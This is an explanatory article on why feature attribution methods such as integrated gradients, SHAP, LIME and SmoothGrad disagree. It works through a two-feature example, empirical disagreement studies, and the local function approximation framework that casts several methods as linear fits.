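# When and why feature attribution methods agree or disagree: the formal frameworks

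## What a feature attribution is, and how two of them can disagree

Feature attribution is a family of machine learning techniques for explaining a single prediction of a trained model. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application and the bank wants to know which entries on the form counted most. A feature attribution method takes the model and the application and returns a number for each input feature, measuring how much that feature mattered to the prediction. The number is positive if the feature pushed the model's score up and negative if it pushed the score down. There are many such methods, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, drew on 56 papers that introduced one. Different methods often return different numbers for the same prediction, and sometimes they rank a different feature first.

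The model is a function f that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) with d features and returns a number f(x). If the model sorts inputs into several classes, f(x) is its score for one chosen class. The attribution is a list φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d).

Most methods also need a baseline, written x′, which is the reference input or distribution of inputs against which they compare the prediction. For example, how much an applicant's salary contributed to a score is undefined until someone chooses a salary to compare it with. A common baseline is all zeros. Sarpong and Commey also list the data average, random samples from the training set, and references suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image.

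With a baseline in place, one can require that the attributions account for the whole difference between the prediction and the prediction at the baseline:

φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness, or efficiency in game theory. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the literature often treats it as desirable. Completeness is a weaker requirement than it may look, because it fixes the total but allows any division of that total among the features.

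Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) holds the attribution method fixed and compares models of different types whose predictions agree. The formal frameworks address a separate problem, in which the model and the input stay the same and only the method changes.

### The main methods

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the output:

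φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount, and it needs no baseline. Early saliency maps for images used its absolute value. Ancona and colleagues point out that this hides whether a feature is evidence for or against a class.

The gradient of a neural network can change sharply between inputs that look alike. SmoothGrad deals with this by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients:

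φᵢ = average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + ξ, with ξ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d this gives wᵢxᵢ, the term that feature i adds to the output. The method's inventors first proposed the multiplication to get sharper images. The method is still in use, and according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), researchers who study the internal workings of language models rediscovered it and renamed it "attribution patching".

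Integrated gradients replaces the single derivative at x by an average of derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline x′ to x, and by the chain rule the output changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate gives f(x) − f(x′), so the method is complete for any differentiable model. The formula reduces to gradient times input if the baseline is zero and the gradient is evaluated only at x.

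Other methods never touch the derivatives. They change the input and watch the output. Occlusion-1, a name that Ancona and colleagues use, sets one feature at a time to zero:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0)

It comes from a technique for images in which a grey patch covers part of the picture. Ancona and colleagues varied the size of the patch and found that the attribution centred on the main subject only when the patches were large. Removing features together evidently has a different effect from removing them one by one.

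LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many random groups of features, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to them:

f(x under mask z) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_dz_d, fitted by weighted least squares

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i keeps its value and 0 if the method removes it. The weights favour masks that leave most of the input intact. As *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) notes, the weighting function is a heuristic choice, so LIME is strictly a family of methods, one for each weighting function.

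SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) has the same additive form but takes its coefficients from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. To apply it to a model one needs a value function v, which gives the model's output when only a chosen subset S of features is present. That in turn requires a removal operation, the rule that fixes what the model receives in place of an absent feature. The Shapley value of feature i is then

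φᵢ = average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders in which the features can arrive, S being the features that arrive before i

The increments along each order add up to the difference between having all features present and having none present, so the average over orders is also complete. Computing the values exactly requires the model's output on all 2^d subsets, which is infeasible for large inputs, so the common variant KernelSHAP estimates them by weighted regression on a sample of subsets. If absent features take their values from one fixed baseline, so that v(S) = f(x_S, x′ elsewhere), the result is the baseline Shapley value.

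Two other methods work backwards through the layers of a neural network. Epsilon-LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) redistributes the output score, layer by layer, over the units that fed into it. DeepLIFT instead redistributes the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline, in proportion to how much each unit's contribution differs from its baseline value.

### One function, five attributions

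A function of two variables is enough to set these methods against each other. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂

at the input x = (1, 2), with the baseline at zero. The output is 2 + 12 = 14, and the output at the baseline is 0.

The partial derivatives are 12·x₁·x₂ and 1 + 6·x₁², so the gradient at (1, 2) is (24, 7). Multiplying each component by its input gives (24 · 1, 7 · 2) = (24, 14).

For Occlusion-1, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 14 to 2, a drop of 12. Setting x₂ to zero lowers it to 0, a drop of 14.

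For integrated gradients, the points on the line from baseline to input are (α, 2α), with α going from 0 to 1. At these points, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 12 · α · 2α = 24α². Its integral from 0 to 1 is 8, and multiplying by x₁ = 1 gives x₁ an attribution of 8. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 1 + 6α². Its integral is 3, and multiplying by x₂ = 2 gives x₂ an attribution of 6.

The Shapley calculation uses four outputs: 0 with both features absent, 0 with only x₁ present, 2 with only x₂ present, and 14 with both. Adding x₁ first increases the output by 0, and adding it second increases it by 12, for an average of 6. Adding x₂ first increases the output by 2, and adding it second increases it by 14, for an average of 8.

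| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Feature ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 24 | 7 | 31 | x₁ |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 14 | 38 | x₁ |
| Occlusion-1 | 12 | 14 | 26 | x₂ |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 6 | 14 | x₁ |
| Baseline Shapley value | 6 | 8 | 14 | x₂ |

Only integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value add up to 14. The term 6·x₁²·x₂ contributes 12 to the output and vanishes if either feature is zero, so Occlusion-1 attributes the full 12 to both features, for a total of 14 + 12 = 26. Gradient times input counts the 12 twice for x₁ and once for x₂, matching their exponents, for a total of 2 + 36 = 38. The 31 in the first row can't be explained this way, because gradients are rates of change and need not sum to the output.

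Completeness does not guarantee that two methods agree. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value both account for the output exactly, using the same model, input and baseline, but they rank the two features in opposite order. The disagreement does not come from an arithmetic mistake or sampling error, so more computation would not remove it.

Changing the baseline can also change the attribution from a single method. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1), where the output is 1, the total to explain becomes 13. The four outputs for the Shapley calculation are then 1, 7, 2 and 14, and the attribution changes from (6, 8) to (9, 4), so x₁ now receives more than x₂. The integrated gradients attribution changes from (8, 6) to (10, 3). *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, counts variation from the settings of one method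 as disagreement, along with variation between methods.

### How much the methods disagree in practice

A deliberately awkward function proves only that disagreement is possible. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2024) provides the standard measurement of how common disagreement is.

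To find out what users of these methods count as a disagreement, they first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients in their daily work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. Almost none of them minded that the numbers differed, since 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods are not directly comparable. The data scientists were troubled when methods picked different top features, ranked the top features differently (18 of 25), gave a feature different signs (19), or reversed the order of two features they cared about, such as salary and credit score (16).

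Ignoring raw values is sensible because different methods can report them in different units. In one set of experiments, SHAP values are in units of probability, while LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the training data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which reports these experiments, compares magnitudes only after dividing each list by the sum of its absolute values.

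Krishna and colleagues built six measures from the interviews. All six use the size of the attributions only to rank features, and lower values mean stronger disagreement.

- Feature agreement is the share of features that the two top-k lists have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a common feature only if it also holds the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.
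- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings of a chosen set of features, from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Whether two attributions agree can depend on the measure used. For the attributions (8, 6) and (6, 8) above, with k = 2, feature agreement and sign agreement are both a perfect 1, while rank agreement and signed rank agreement are 0 and rank correlation is −1. The gradient (24, 7) and gradient times input (24, 14), however, score 1 on all six measures.

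The experiments covered six methods: the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. Two of the four datasets were tables: COMPAS, with 7 features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. The team trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model on these tables. They applied the gradient methods only to the first two models, because tree models have no useful gradient. The other two datasets were news sentences (AG_News), classified by a recurrent neural network, and ImageNet photographs, classified by ResNet-18. For methods that rely on sampling, the team raised the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, or went well beyond the recommended number.

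On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 possible pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on more than one defendant, meaning that for those people the two methods' rankings were closer to opposite than to identical. Feature agreement looked better, partly because the team compared top-5 lists drawn from only 7 features. Any two such lists must share at least 3 features, and two random ones would share about 71% of their features on average.

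The methods agreed less on text. For the top 11 words of each sentence, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

Agreement varied most on images. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 and a feature agreement of about 0.95, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, which is effectively none. The results for the two pairs are not comparable, however, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored a limited number of image segments, while the gradient methods scored individual pixels.

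On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, whichever measure, list length or model the team used. Pairs that crossed between those two groups disagreed consistently. This pattern is the best sign in the data that disagreement is systematic and not just noise. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect it, by proving that the gradient is a limiting case of SmoothGrad and gradient times input is a limiting case of integrated gradients.

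Krishna and colleagues report two other patterns, with weaker evidence. Disagreement was similar or stronger for the neural network than for the logistic regression, which they tentatively explain by the network's complexity. It was also sometimes stronger on German Credit than on COMPAS, possibly because German Credit has more features. But they saw no drastic change overall when they tested tables with up to 128 features, although LIME and KernelSHAP disagreed more with the other methods on the largest table.

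They also ran an online study with 25 participants from universities and companies, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions, and in 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. That figure is weak evidence of how often methods conflict, because the team picked the examples, and the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on whether the team picked them for high disagreement or for maximum rank correlation.

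When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was available and gradient times input 7.0%. Their reasons were mostly a method's reputation, theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%), or the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Of the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreement in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb such as "picking their favorite method", and another 36% had no clear procedure. Together, these 12 people make up the paper's headline figure of 86% for ad hoc or uncertain practice. Both samples came from mailing lists for people interested in explainable machine learning, so neither can be used to estimate what data scientists in general do.

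More recent measurements mostly address related questions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same predictions of a neural network for tabular data. On German Credit and a diabetes dataset, the top feature stayed first in about 96–97% of cases. On GMSC, another credit dataset, the figure was only 70.2% or 80.3%, depending on the method used to draw the background samples that stand in for absent features. Sampling noise alone can therefore change the top feature, so a comparison between methods has to rule it out, as Krishna and colleagues tried to do with convergence checks. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* addresses this problem by first comparing each explainer with itself across random seeds.

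Averaging over many predictions can make methods look more alike than they are on individual predictions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over randomly drawn baselines, on a medical model whose input is several channels of recorded signals. The methods agreed very strongly on which channels matter overall, but their attributions on individual cases agreed much less for some important channels, including the pulse.

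### Where the differences could come from

Researchers classify the causes of disagreement differently. Sarpong and Commey trace it to five choices built into a method: value function, reference, path, perturbation distribution and conservation rule. *GRANITE* (2026) uses two causes once the type of explanation is fixed: how a method masks features and how it handles their joint effects. Han and colleagues also use two, a neighbourhood and a loss function. These accounts and the methods above suggest five candidate causes.

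One is the neighbourhood, the distribution of altered inputs over which an explanation is meant to match the model. In the running example, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation σ gives the attribution (24, 7 + 6σ²). When σ is small, x₁ has the larger attribution. At σ = 2 the attribution is (24, 31), so x₂ has the larger one, although the model and the input have not changed.

Two attributions can also disagree because they use different removal operations. Replacing an absent feature with zero, a typical value, or values drawn from the data produces different model outputs, which changes every attribution that compares those outputs.

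Methods may also differ in the quantity they measure. For x₁, the gradient gives 24, the rate of change in the output per unit of x₁ near the input, while occlusion-1 gives 12, the amount the output falls when x₁ is set to zero. Because these numbers have different units, they would not be comparable even if the methods matched in every other choice.

Epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT use a propagation rule, which sets how a score passes back through each layer. They need the network itself, not only the function it computes, so the formula x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂ has no epsilon-LRP attribution until someone builds a network that computes it.

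The remaining candidate is how the methods divide interactions, the parts of a prediction that features produce only jointly. This accounts for the reversal in the table. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value both credit x₂ with the 2 that it produces alone. The other 12 exists only when both features are present. Integrated gradients assigns 8 of it to x₁ and 4 to x₂, while the Shapley value assigns 6 to each.

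## Attributions as linear fits to the model over a neighbourhood

Han and colleagues argue that eight common methods all fit a linear model to f, and that the methods disagree because they use different altered inputs or different loss functions for the fit. They call this view local function approximation (LFA).

Suppose a model has a single feature, with f(t) = t², and we want to explain its output of 9 at t = 3. The line that best fits the model at many inputs scattered symmetrically around 3 has slope 6, the derivative of f at t = 3. The line that best fits it at only t = 0 and t = 3 passes through the outputs 0 and 9, so its slope is 3.

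### The definition

To set up a local function approximation around an input x, one makes four choices:

- A class G of simple models, which supplies the explanation g. In all eight methods G contains the linear models g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, and the attribution is the list of weights w.
- A distribution Z of random noise ξ.
- An operation ⊕, either addition or multiplication, that combines the input with the noise into an altered input x ⊕ ξ.
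- A loss ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) that measures how far g is from f at the altered input.

The noise and the operation together determine the neighbourhood. The explanation is then

g* = the model g in G with the smallest average loss ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over noise ξ from Z

Han and colleagues count a loss as valid only if its average is zero exactly when f(x ⊕ ξ) = g(x ⊕ ξ) for every ξ in the neighbourhood. This condition is the basis for model recovery, the test they later use to choose among methods.

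LIME introduced the idea of explaining a prediction by a local fit, but the LFA definition is stricter because it requires f and g to take the same inputs. LIME as first proposed fits a model of binary variables to a model whose inputs may be continuous, which Han and colleagues do not consider true function approximation. They also want the perturbed inputs split into training, validation and test sets, as with any fitted model, because g could otherwise overfit a small sample. To their knowledge, no implementation of LIME does this.

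### Eight methods in one table

C-LIME, the only one of the eight methods not yet described, is a variant of LIME for continuous features. It samples inputs from a normal distribution centred on x, whereas LIME switches features on and off, and it drops LIME's penalty on large weights (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*).

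The table below follows the one by Han and colleagues. In it, x ⊙ ξ multiplies each feature by its own noise value.

| Method | Altered input | Noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x + ξ | Normal, standard deviation σ | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x + ξ | Normal, standard deviation σ | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | x + ξ | Normal, σ → 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | ξx | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
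| Gradient times input | ξx | Uniform between a and 1, a → 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | x ⊙ ξ | Masks of 0s and 1s, exponential kernel | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | x ⊙ ξ | Masks of 0s and 1s, Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | x ⊙ ξ | Random masks with a single 1 | Squared error |

A kernel here is a rule that gives each mask a weight. Multiplying a feature by 0 sets it to zero, so the baseline throughout the table is all zeros. For a different baseline x′, the altered input is x′ + ξ ⊙ (x − x′).

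C-LIME is an instance of LFA by definition. Theorem 1 of the paper covers the four gradient methods, and Theorem 2 covers LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the proof mostly restates the original method in new notation. The gradient methods are more surprising instances of LFA because nobody designed them as fits.

### SmoothGrad as a best fit

The gradient-matching loss is what brings these methods into the framework:

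ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) = ‖∇f(x ⊕ ξ) − ∇g(x ⊕ ξ)‖², with both gradients taken with respect to ξ

This loss is the squared distance between the gradient of the model and the gradient of the fitted linear model g. Researchers had already used it to train generative models and to transfer what one network has learned to another, but Han and colleagues know of no earlier use in explaining predictions. Adding a constant to g leaves its gradient unchanged, so the loss determines g only up to a constant. This doesn't affect the attribution, which consists only of g's weights.

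For SmoothGrad the altered input is x + ξ. Increasing ξᵢ by a small amount has the same effect as increasing xᵢ by that amount, so the gradient of f(x + ξ) with respect to the noise is the ordinary gradient of f at the point x + ξ. The gradient of the linear model is w everywhere. The average loss is therefore

L(w) = average of ‖∇f(x + ξ) − w‖²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

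−2 · average of (∇f(x + ξ) − w) = 0, so w = average of ∇f(x + ξ)

This is the SmoothGrad formula. The argument uses only the fact that the mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. It also holds for any finite sample, so the fit and SmoothGrad give identical results when they use the same n noise values.

For the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2), the result is again (24, 7 + 6σ²). The derivation also gives a measure of fit, because the smallest achievable loss equals the total variance of the gradient over the neighbourhood, which here is 864σ² + 216σ⁴. At σ = 0.1 this is about 8.7, which is small beside the squared length of the attribution, about 626. At σ = 2 it is 6,912, while the squared length of the attribution (24, 31) is only 1,537. The linear model then describes f poorly over its own neighbourhood, and a user could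 not tell this from the two reported numbers.

C-LIME uses the same neighbourhood with squared error:

L(w) = average of (f(x + ξ) − w·ξ)²

Setting its derivative to zero gives σ²w = the average of ξ·f(x + ξ). For normal noise, the right-hand side equals σ² times the average of ∇f(x + ξ), by Stein's lemma. So w is again the average gradient. C-LIME and SmoothGrad therefore give the same attribution despite their different losses, although they now agree only as the number of samples grows. Agarwal and colleagues had already given a different proof of this convergence in 2021.

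### Integrated gradients, and a detail in the proof

For integrated gradients the noise multiplies the input. By the chain rule, the derivative of f(x ⊙ ξ) with respect to ξᵢ is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x ⊙ ξ. The proof gives the linear model the noise ξ as its input, so that its gradient is w. The average loss is then

L(w) = average of ‖x ⊙ ∇f(x ⊙ ξ) − w‖²

and by the same argument as before its minimum is at

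wᵢ = xᵢ · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ at x ⊙ ξ

The factor xᵢ appears because the linear model g is given ξ as its input. If g were given the altered input x ⊙ ξ, as the definition of LFA requires, the factor would cancel and the weights would be the average gradient alone. Han and colleagues point this out when they discuss model recovery.

The formula for w gives integrated gradients only if it averages over points on the straight line from the baseline to x, which requires every coordinate to receive the same noise value. Han and colleagues' table specifies a single number for ξ, but their proof in the appendix uses a vector ξ with d coordinates "~ Uniform(0, 1)", which most readers would take to mean d independent draws. Independent draws spread the altered inputs over the whole box between the baseline and x and change the result.

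In the running example, the altered input is (ξ₁, 2ξ₂), and the partial derivatives there are 24·ξ₁·ξ₂ and 1 + 6·ξ₁². If ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent, the average of ξ₁·ξ₂ is ½ · ½ = ¼, so x₁ receives 1 · 24 · ¼ = 6. The average of ξ₁² is ⅓, so x₂ receives 2 · (1 + 2) = 6. The attribution is (6, 6), which adds up to 12 instead of the required 14. If both coordinates instead share one value α, the average of α·α is ⅓ rather than ¼, so the attribution is again (8, 6).

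Treating ξ as a single number does not work either, because the derivative of f(ξx) with respect to ξ is then also a single number, and matching it fixes only the sum of the weights. In the running example, any pair of weights that sums to 14 would minimise the loss, including (8, 6) from integrated gradients and (6, 8) from the baseline Shapley value. The derivation works, and Theorem 1 is correct, if one differentiates with respect to each coordinate separately and then sets all the coordinates to the same random value.

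We get gradient times input by restricting the shared value to the range from a to 1 and moving a towards 1. The altered inputs then converge to x, so the average gradient converges to the gradient at x.

### LIME and KernelSHAP as one regression

LIME and KernelSHAP both choose φ₀ and w to minimise

the sum over masks ξ of π(ξ) · (f(x ⊙ ξ) − φ₀ − w·ξ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here π(ξ) is the weight of a mask, and λ sets the size of a penalty on large weights. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, a generalisation of LIME, show that the two methods share this form and differ only in π and in the penalty, which KernelSHAP omits. For a mask that keeps k of the d features, the weights are

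LIME: π = exp(−(d − k)/σ²)

KernelSHAP: π = (d − 1) / [(d choose k) · k · (d − k)]

Versions of LIME differ in the distance inside the exponential. This one counts the features removed.

LIME favours masks that remove few features, while KernelSHAP favours masks that remove either few features or nearly all of them. Suppose there are ten features and σ is set so that LIME's weight halves with each feature removed. A mask that removes one feature then has weight 1/2, one that removes five has 1/32, and one that removes nine has 1/512. KernelSHAP gives the same three masks weights of 0.1, about 0.0014 and 0.1. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (2021) explains that the weight is high at both ends because the output when only a few features are present isolates their effects.

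Doubling a mask's weight in a regression has the same effect as drawing it twice as often, so LFA can express a weighting function as a neighbourhood distribution. Tan and colleagues show that, with LIME's weights, the equivalent distribution keeps each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

Weighting the samples and sampling directly from the equivalent distribution give the same attribution in the limit, but direct sampling converges much faster. With 20 image segments and LIME's default σ of 0.25, a mask that removes half the segments has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Nearly all the masks that LIME draws remove about half the segments, so they contribute almost nothing to the fit, and the penalty term pulls the attribution towards zero. Tan and colleagues show an image for which two random seeds gave clearly different explanations even with 16,384 samples. Some of the disagreement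 that users see between LIME and other methods could therefore come from slow convergence rather than from the neighbourhood.

The running example shows how much the weights matter when there is no sampling error. No linear model fits all four of its outputs (0, 0, 2 and 14) exactly, so the weights determine how the error is distributed across the four points.

- If all four masks have equal weight, the attribution is (6, 8).
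- If the weight halves with each feature removed, as in LIME without a penalty, it is (8, 10).
- With the KernelSHAP weights it is (6, 8), the baseline Shapley value.

Equal weights and KernelSHAP agree here because there are only two features. In general, equal weights yield the Banzhaf value, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains. The Banzhaf value is related to the Shapley value but weights all subsets equally when averaging a feature's increments. The same paper argues that a very narrow LIME kernel reproduces Occlusion. This holds in the running example, where the attribution tends to (12, 14) as the weight of each further removal goes to zero. More generally, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes how several kernels lead to known values from game theory. Han and colleagues omit the constant φ₀ from the linear model, which also changes the equal-weight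 attribution, from (6, 8) to (4, 6).

Only the attribution (6, 8) adds up to 14. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that a regression of this kind is complete only if the empty and full masks have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match f exactly at the baseline and at x. The KernelSHAP formula has this property because it divides by zero at k = 0 and k = d. A probability distribution can't contain infinite weights, so KernelSHAP is an LFA over the remaining masks with two exact constraints, which the table omits.

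The Occlusion row needs a larger correction. Each of its masks keeps a single feature, so fitting a linear model to f(x ⊙ ξ) over those masks by squared error would give each feature the output it produces alone, which is (0, 2) in the running example. Occlusion gives (12, 14). To get that result, Han and colleagues replace the model's output in the loss with f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − ξ)), the drop in output when the chosen feature is set to zero. The squared error in the Occlusion row therefore uses a different target from the LIME and KernelSHAP rows.

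Some of these neighbourhoods are also too large to be called "local" without qualification. Tan and colleagues found that on ImageNet, the distance between LIME's altered images and the original is typically about 0.7 times the length of the original image vector. LIME gives nearer masks more weight, but weighting can't make the fit local when none of the sampled inputs are close to x.

### Methods outside the framework

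Han and colleagues list several well-known methods that are not instances of LFA. Two of them, DeepLIFT and LRP, do not qualify because they lack implementation invariance, the property that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. A best fit to f depends only on the outputs and gradients of f, so an attribution that changes when someone rewires the network without changing its function cannot be a best fit.

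They exclude guided backpropagation for the same reason, and also because theoretical work by Nie and colleagues indicates that its result does not depend on the model it is meant to explain. Such an attribution would match f only by accident. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer but sets negative entries to zero as it passes back through the network. Han and colleagues say that Grad-CAM is also independent of the model, citing work on the gradients of class scores. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps in the last convolutional layer of an image network by the gradient of the class score, then enlarges the combined map to the size of the image.

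Unsigned gradients, which early saliency maps used, are a borderline case. One can write a loss whose minimiser is the absolute value of the gradient, but the explanation's weights can then never be negative. If f is linear with a negative weight, the explanation is wrong even though the loss is zero, so the loss is not valid.

These exclusions hold in general, but for some networks DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP coincide with gradient times input, which is in the table. The original theorems cover only eight methods, so the common claim that all feature attribution is local function approximation is too strong. Zhang and colleagues come close to making that claim when they write that feature attribution performs function approximation over the space of input features, although their own catalogue of methods includes guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM.

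### Checking the correspondence on real models

Han and colleagues also tested whether the fits and the original methods return the same numbers in practice. Their main dataset, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 observations of countries between 2000 and 2015. The task was to predict life expectancy from 20 continuous features, such as health expenditure and immunisation rates. The model in the main results was a neural network with three hidden layers of eight units each.

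The team explained 100 randomly selected test points with seven methods, leaving out C-LIME. They computed each explanation twice, once with the standard implementation in Captum, a library from Meta, and once by fitting a linear model as specified in the table. For each fit, they used 1,000 altered inputs per point, held out a fifth of them for testing, and optimised the weights by stochastic gradient descent. They then measured the L1 distance between explanations, the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

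Each method was closest to its own LFA counterpart. When the team shrank the noise, the fit for SmoothGrad approached the gradient, and the fit for integrated gradients approached gradient times input. They report similar results with the other networks, linear and logistic regression, cosine distance, and a second dataset of 9,871 home equity credit applications.

This is good evidence that the table describes what the software computes. It is weak support for the theorems, which don't need experiments, and it doesn't test whether neighbourhoods and losses are the best way to explain disagreement.

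In the same comparison, SmoothGrad and the gradient formed one cluster, and LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed the other. This fits the split that Krishna and colleagues saw on tabular data, but there are two reasons to be cautious about the match.

The clusters coincide with a difference in units. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure change in output per unit of input, whereas the other five methods multiply by the input in some way. Han and colleagues had scaled all features to lie between 0 and 1, so the multiplication makes most entries smaller, and L1 distance counts this as disagreement. Cosine distance ignores an attribution's overall length, but it still changes when the entries are multiplied by different numbers.

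The other reason is that the models may have been nearly linear. On the WHO test set, linear regression had a mean squared error of 9.80 × 10⁻⁵, and the three-layer network improved on this by only about 16%. On the credit data, the networks were 75% accurate and logistic regression 74%. Similar accuracy does not prove that the functions are similar. But if the models were nearly linear, the five methods in the larger cluster would group together whatever neighbourhoods they used, because all five give wᵢxᵢ for an exactly linear model.

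### Whether any vector would fit

An obvious objection to this kind of unification is that every attribution minimises some loss, so showing that eight methods do is not informative. Any list of numbers φ, for example, is the minimiser over w of the loss ‖w − φ‖².

Han and colleagues' validity condition rules out the loss ‖w − φ‖², because it is zero at w = φ whether or not the linear model matches f. The condition also rules out unsigned gradients, which people have used in practice. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) makes a related, more general argument that an explanation can be made to support any conclusion unless it stays close to the model over its region.

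The reply is correct, but it constrains the loss only when a linear model can match f perfectly. When f is not linear over the neighbourhood, no linear model reaches zero loss, and validity places almost no limit on which one minimises it. For example, we can multiply the average squared error by 1 + M‖w − φ‖², where M is a large number. The product is still zero exactly when f and g match, but if no match is possible, increasing M brings the minimiser arbitrarily close to φ. So for the non-linear models that people most want explained, a valid loss exists for almost any attribution.

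Some of the eight methods do not strictly satisfy the condition. Occlusion's loss compares the linear model with a difference of outputs, so a zero loss does not mean that f and g agree. Integrated gradients fails the condition because its neighbourhood is a line. Consider f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). The output is zero at every point on the line from the baseline, so a linear model with weights (0, 0) matches f perfectly over the neighbourhood. But the gradient-matching loss of that model is positive, because f changes as x moves off the line, and integrated gradients returns (½, −½). The proof that gradient matching is a valid loss relies on differentiating the equation f = g, which requires the two functions to agree throughout a region.

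The framework is informative mainly because it uses only two standard losses and a few simple kinds of noise, none of them constructed to reproduce a particular answer on a particular input. These are enough to explain why SmoothGrad approaches the gradient and why C-LIME and SmoothGrad converge, whereas a loss that already contains φ would explain neither. The framework explains less about Occlusion, where the loss needed a special target.

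### How later work uses the framework

Later unifications often adopt a narrower version. Tan and colleagues' framework expresses LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad, the gradient and two further variants of LIME as weighted fits with squared error. They use it to design new methods, such as a version of LIME that samples around the input without favouring the side nearer the baseline. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses their formula to write the first four of these methods as one objective. Neither paper needs the gradient-matching loss, because squared error with normal noise leads to SmoothGrad.

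Sarpong and Commey cite LFA to support a different idea, that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. In their scheme, the distribution of altered inputs matters for methods such as LIME and Occlusion, while the choice of path matters for integrated gradients. LFA treats that path as another neighbourhood.

Zhang and colleagues adopt the whole framework, including the table and the validity condition, and use it to explain why methods disagree. They also suggest extending it to data attribution, which scores the training examples behind a prediction, and component attribution, which scores the internal parts of a network. Some existing methods already look like LIME with different inputs. Datamodels, for instance, fits a linear model that predicts an output from the subset of training examples used to train the network. Zhang and colleagues offer the extension as a hypothesis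 and do not prove equivalents of Theorems 1 and 2 for either kind of attribution.

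## What happens to surrogate explanations as the neighbourhood shrinks

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to a complicated one to explain it, such as the linear models in LIME and C-LIME. Its neighbourhood has an adjustable width, which is σ in C-LIME and the kernel width in LIME. As the width shrinks, C-LIME tends to the gradient and LIME tends to Occlusion-1, so surrogates can disagree even when their neighbourhoods are very small.

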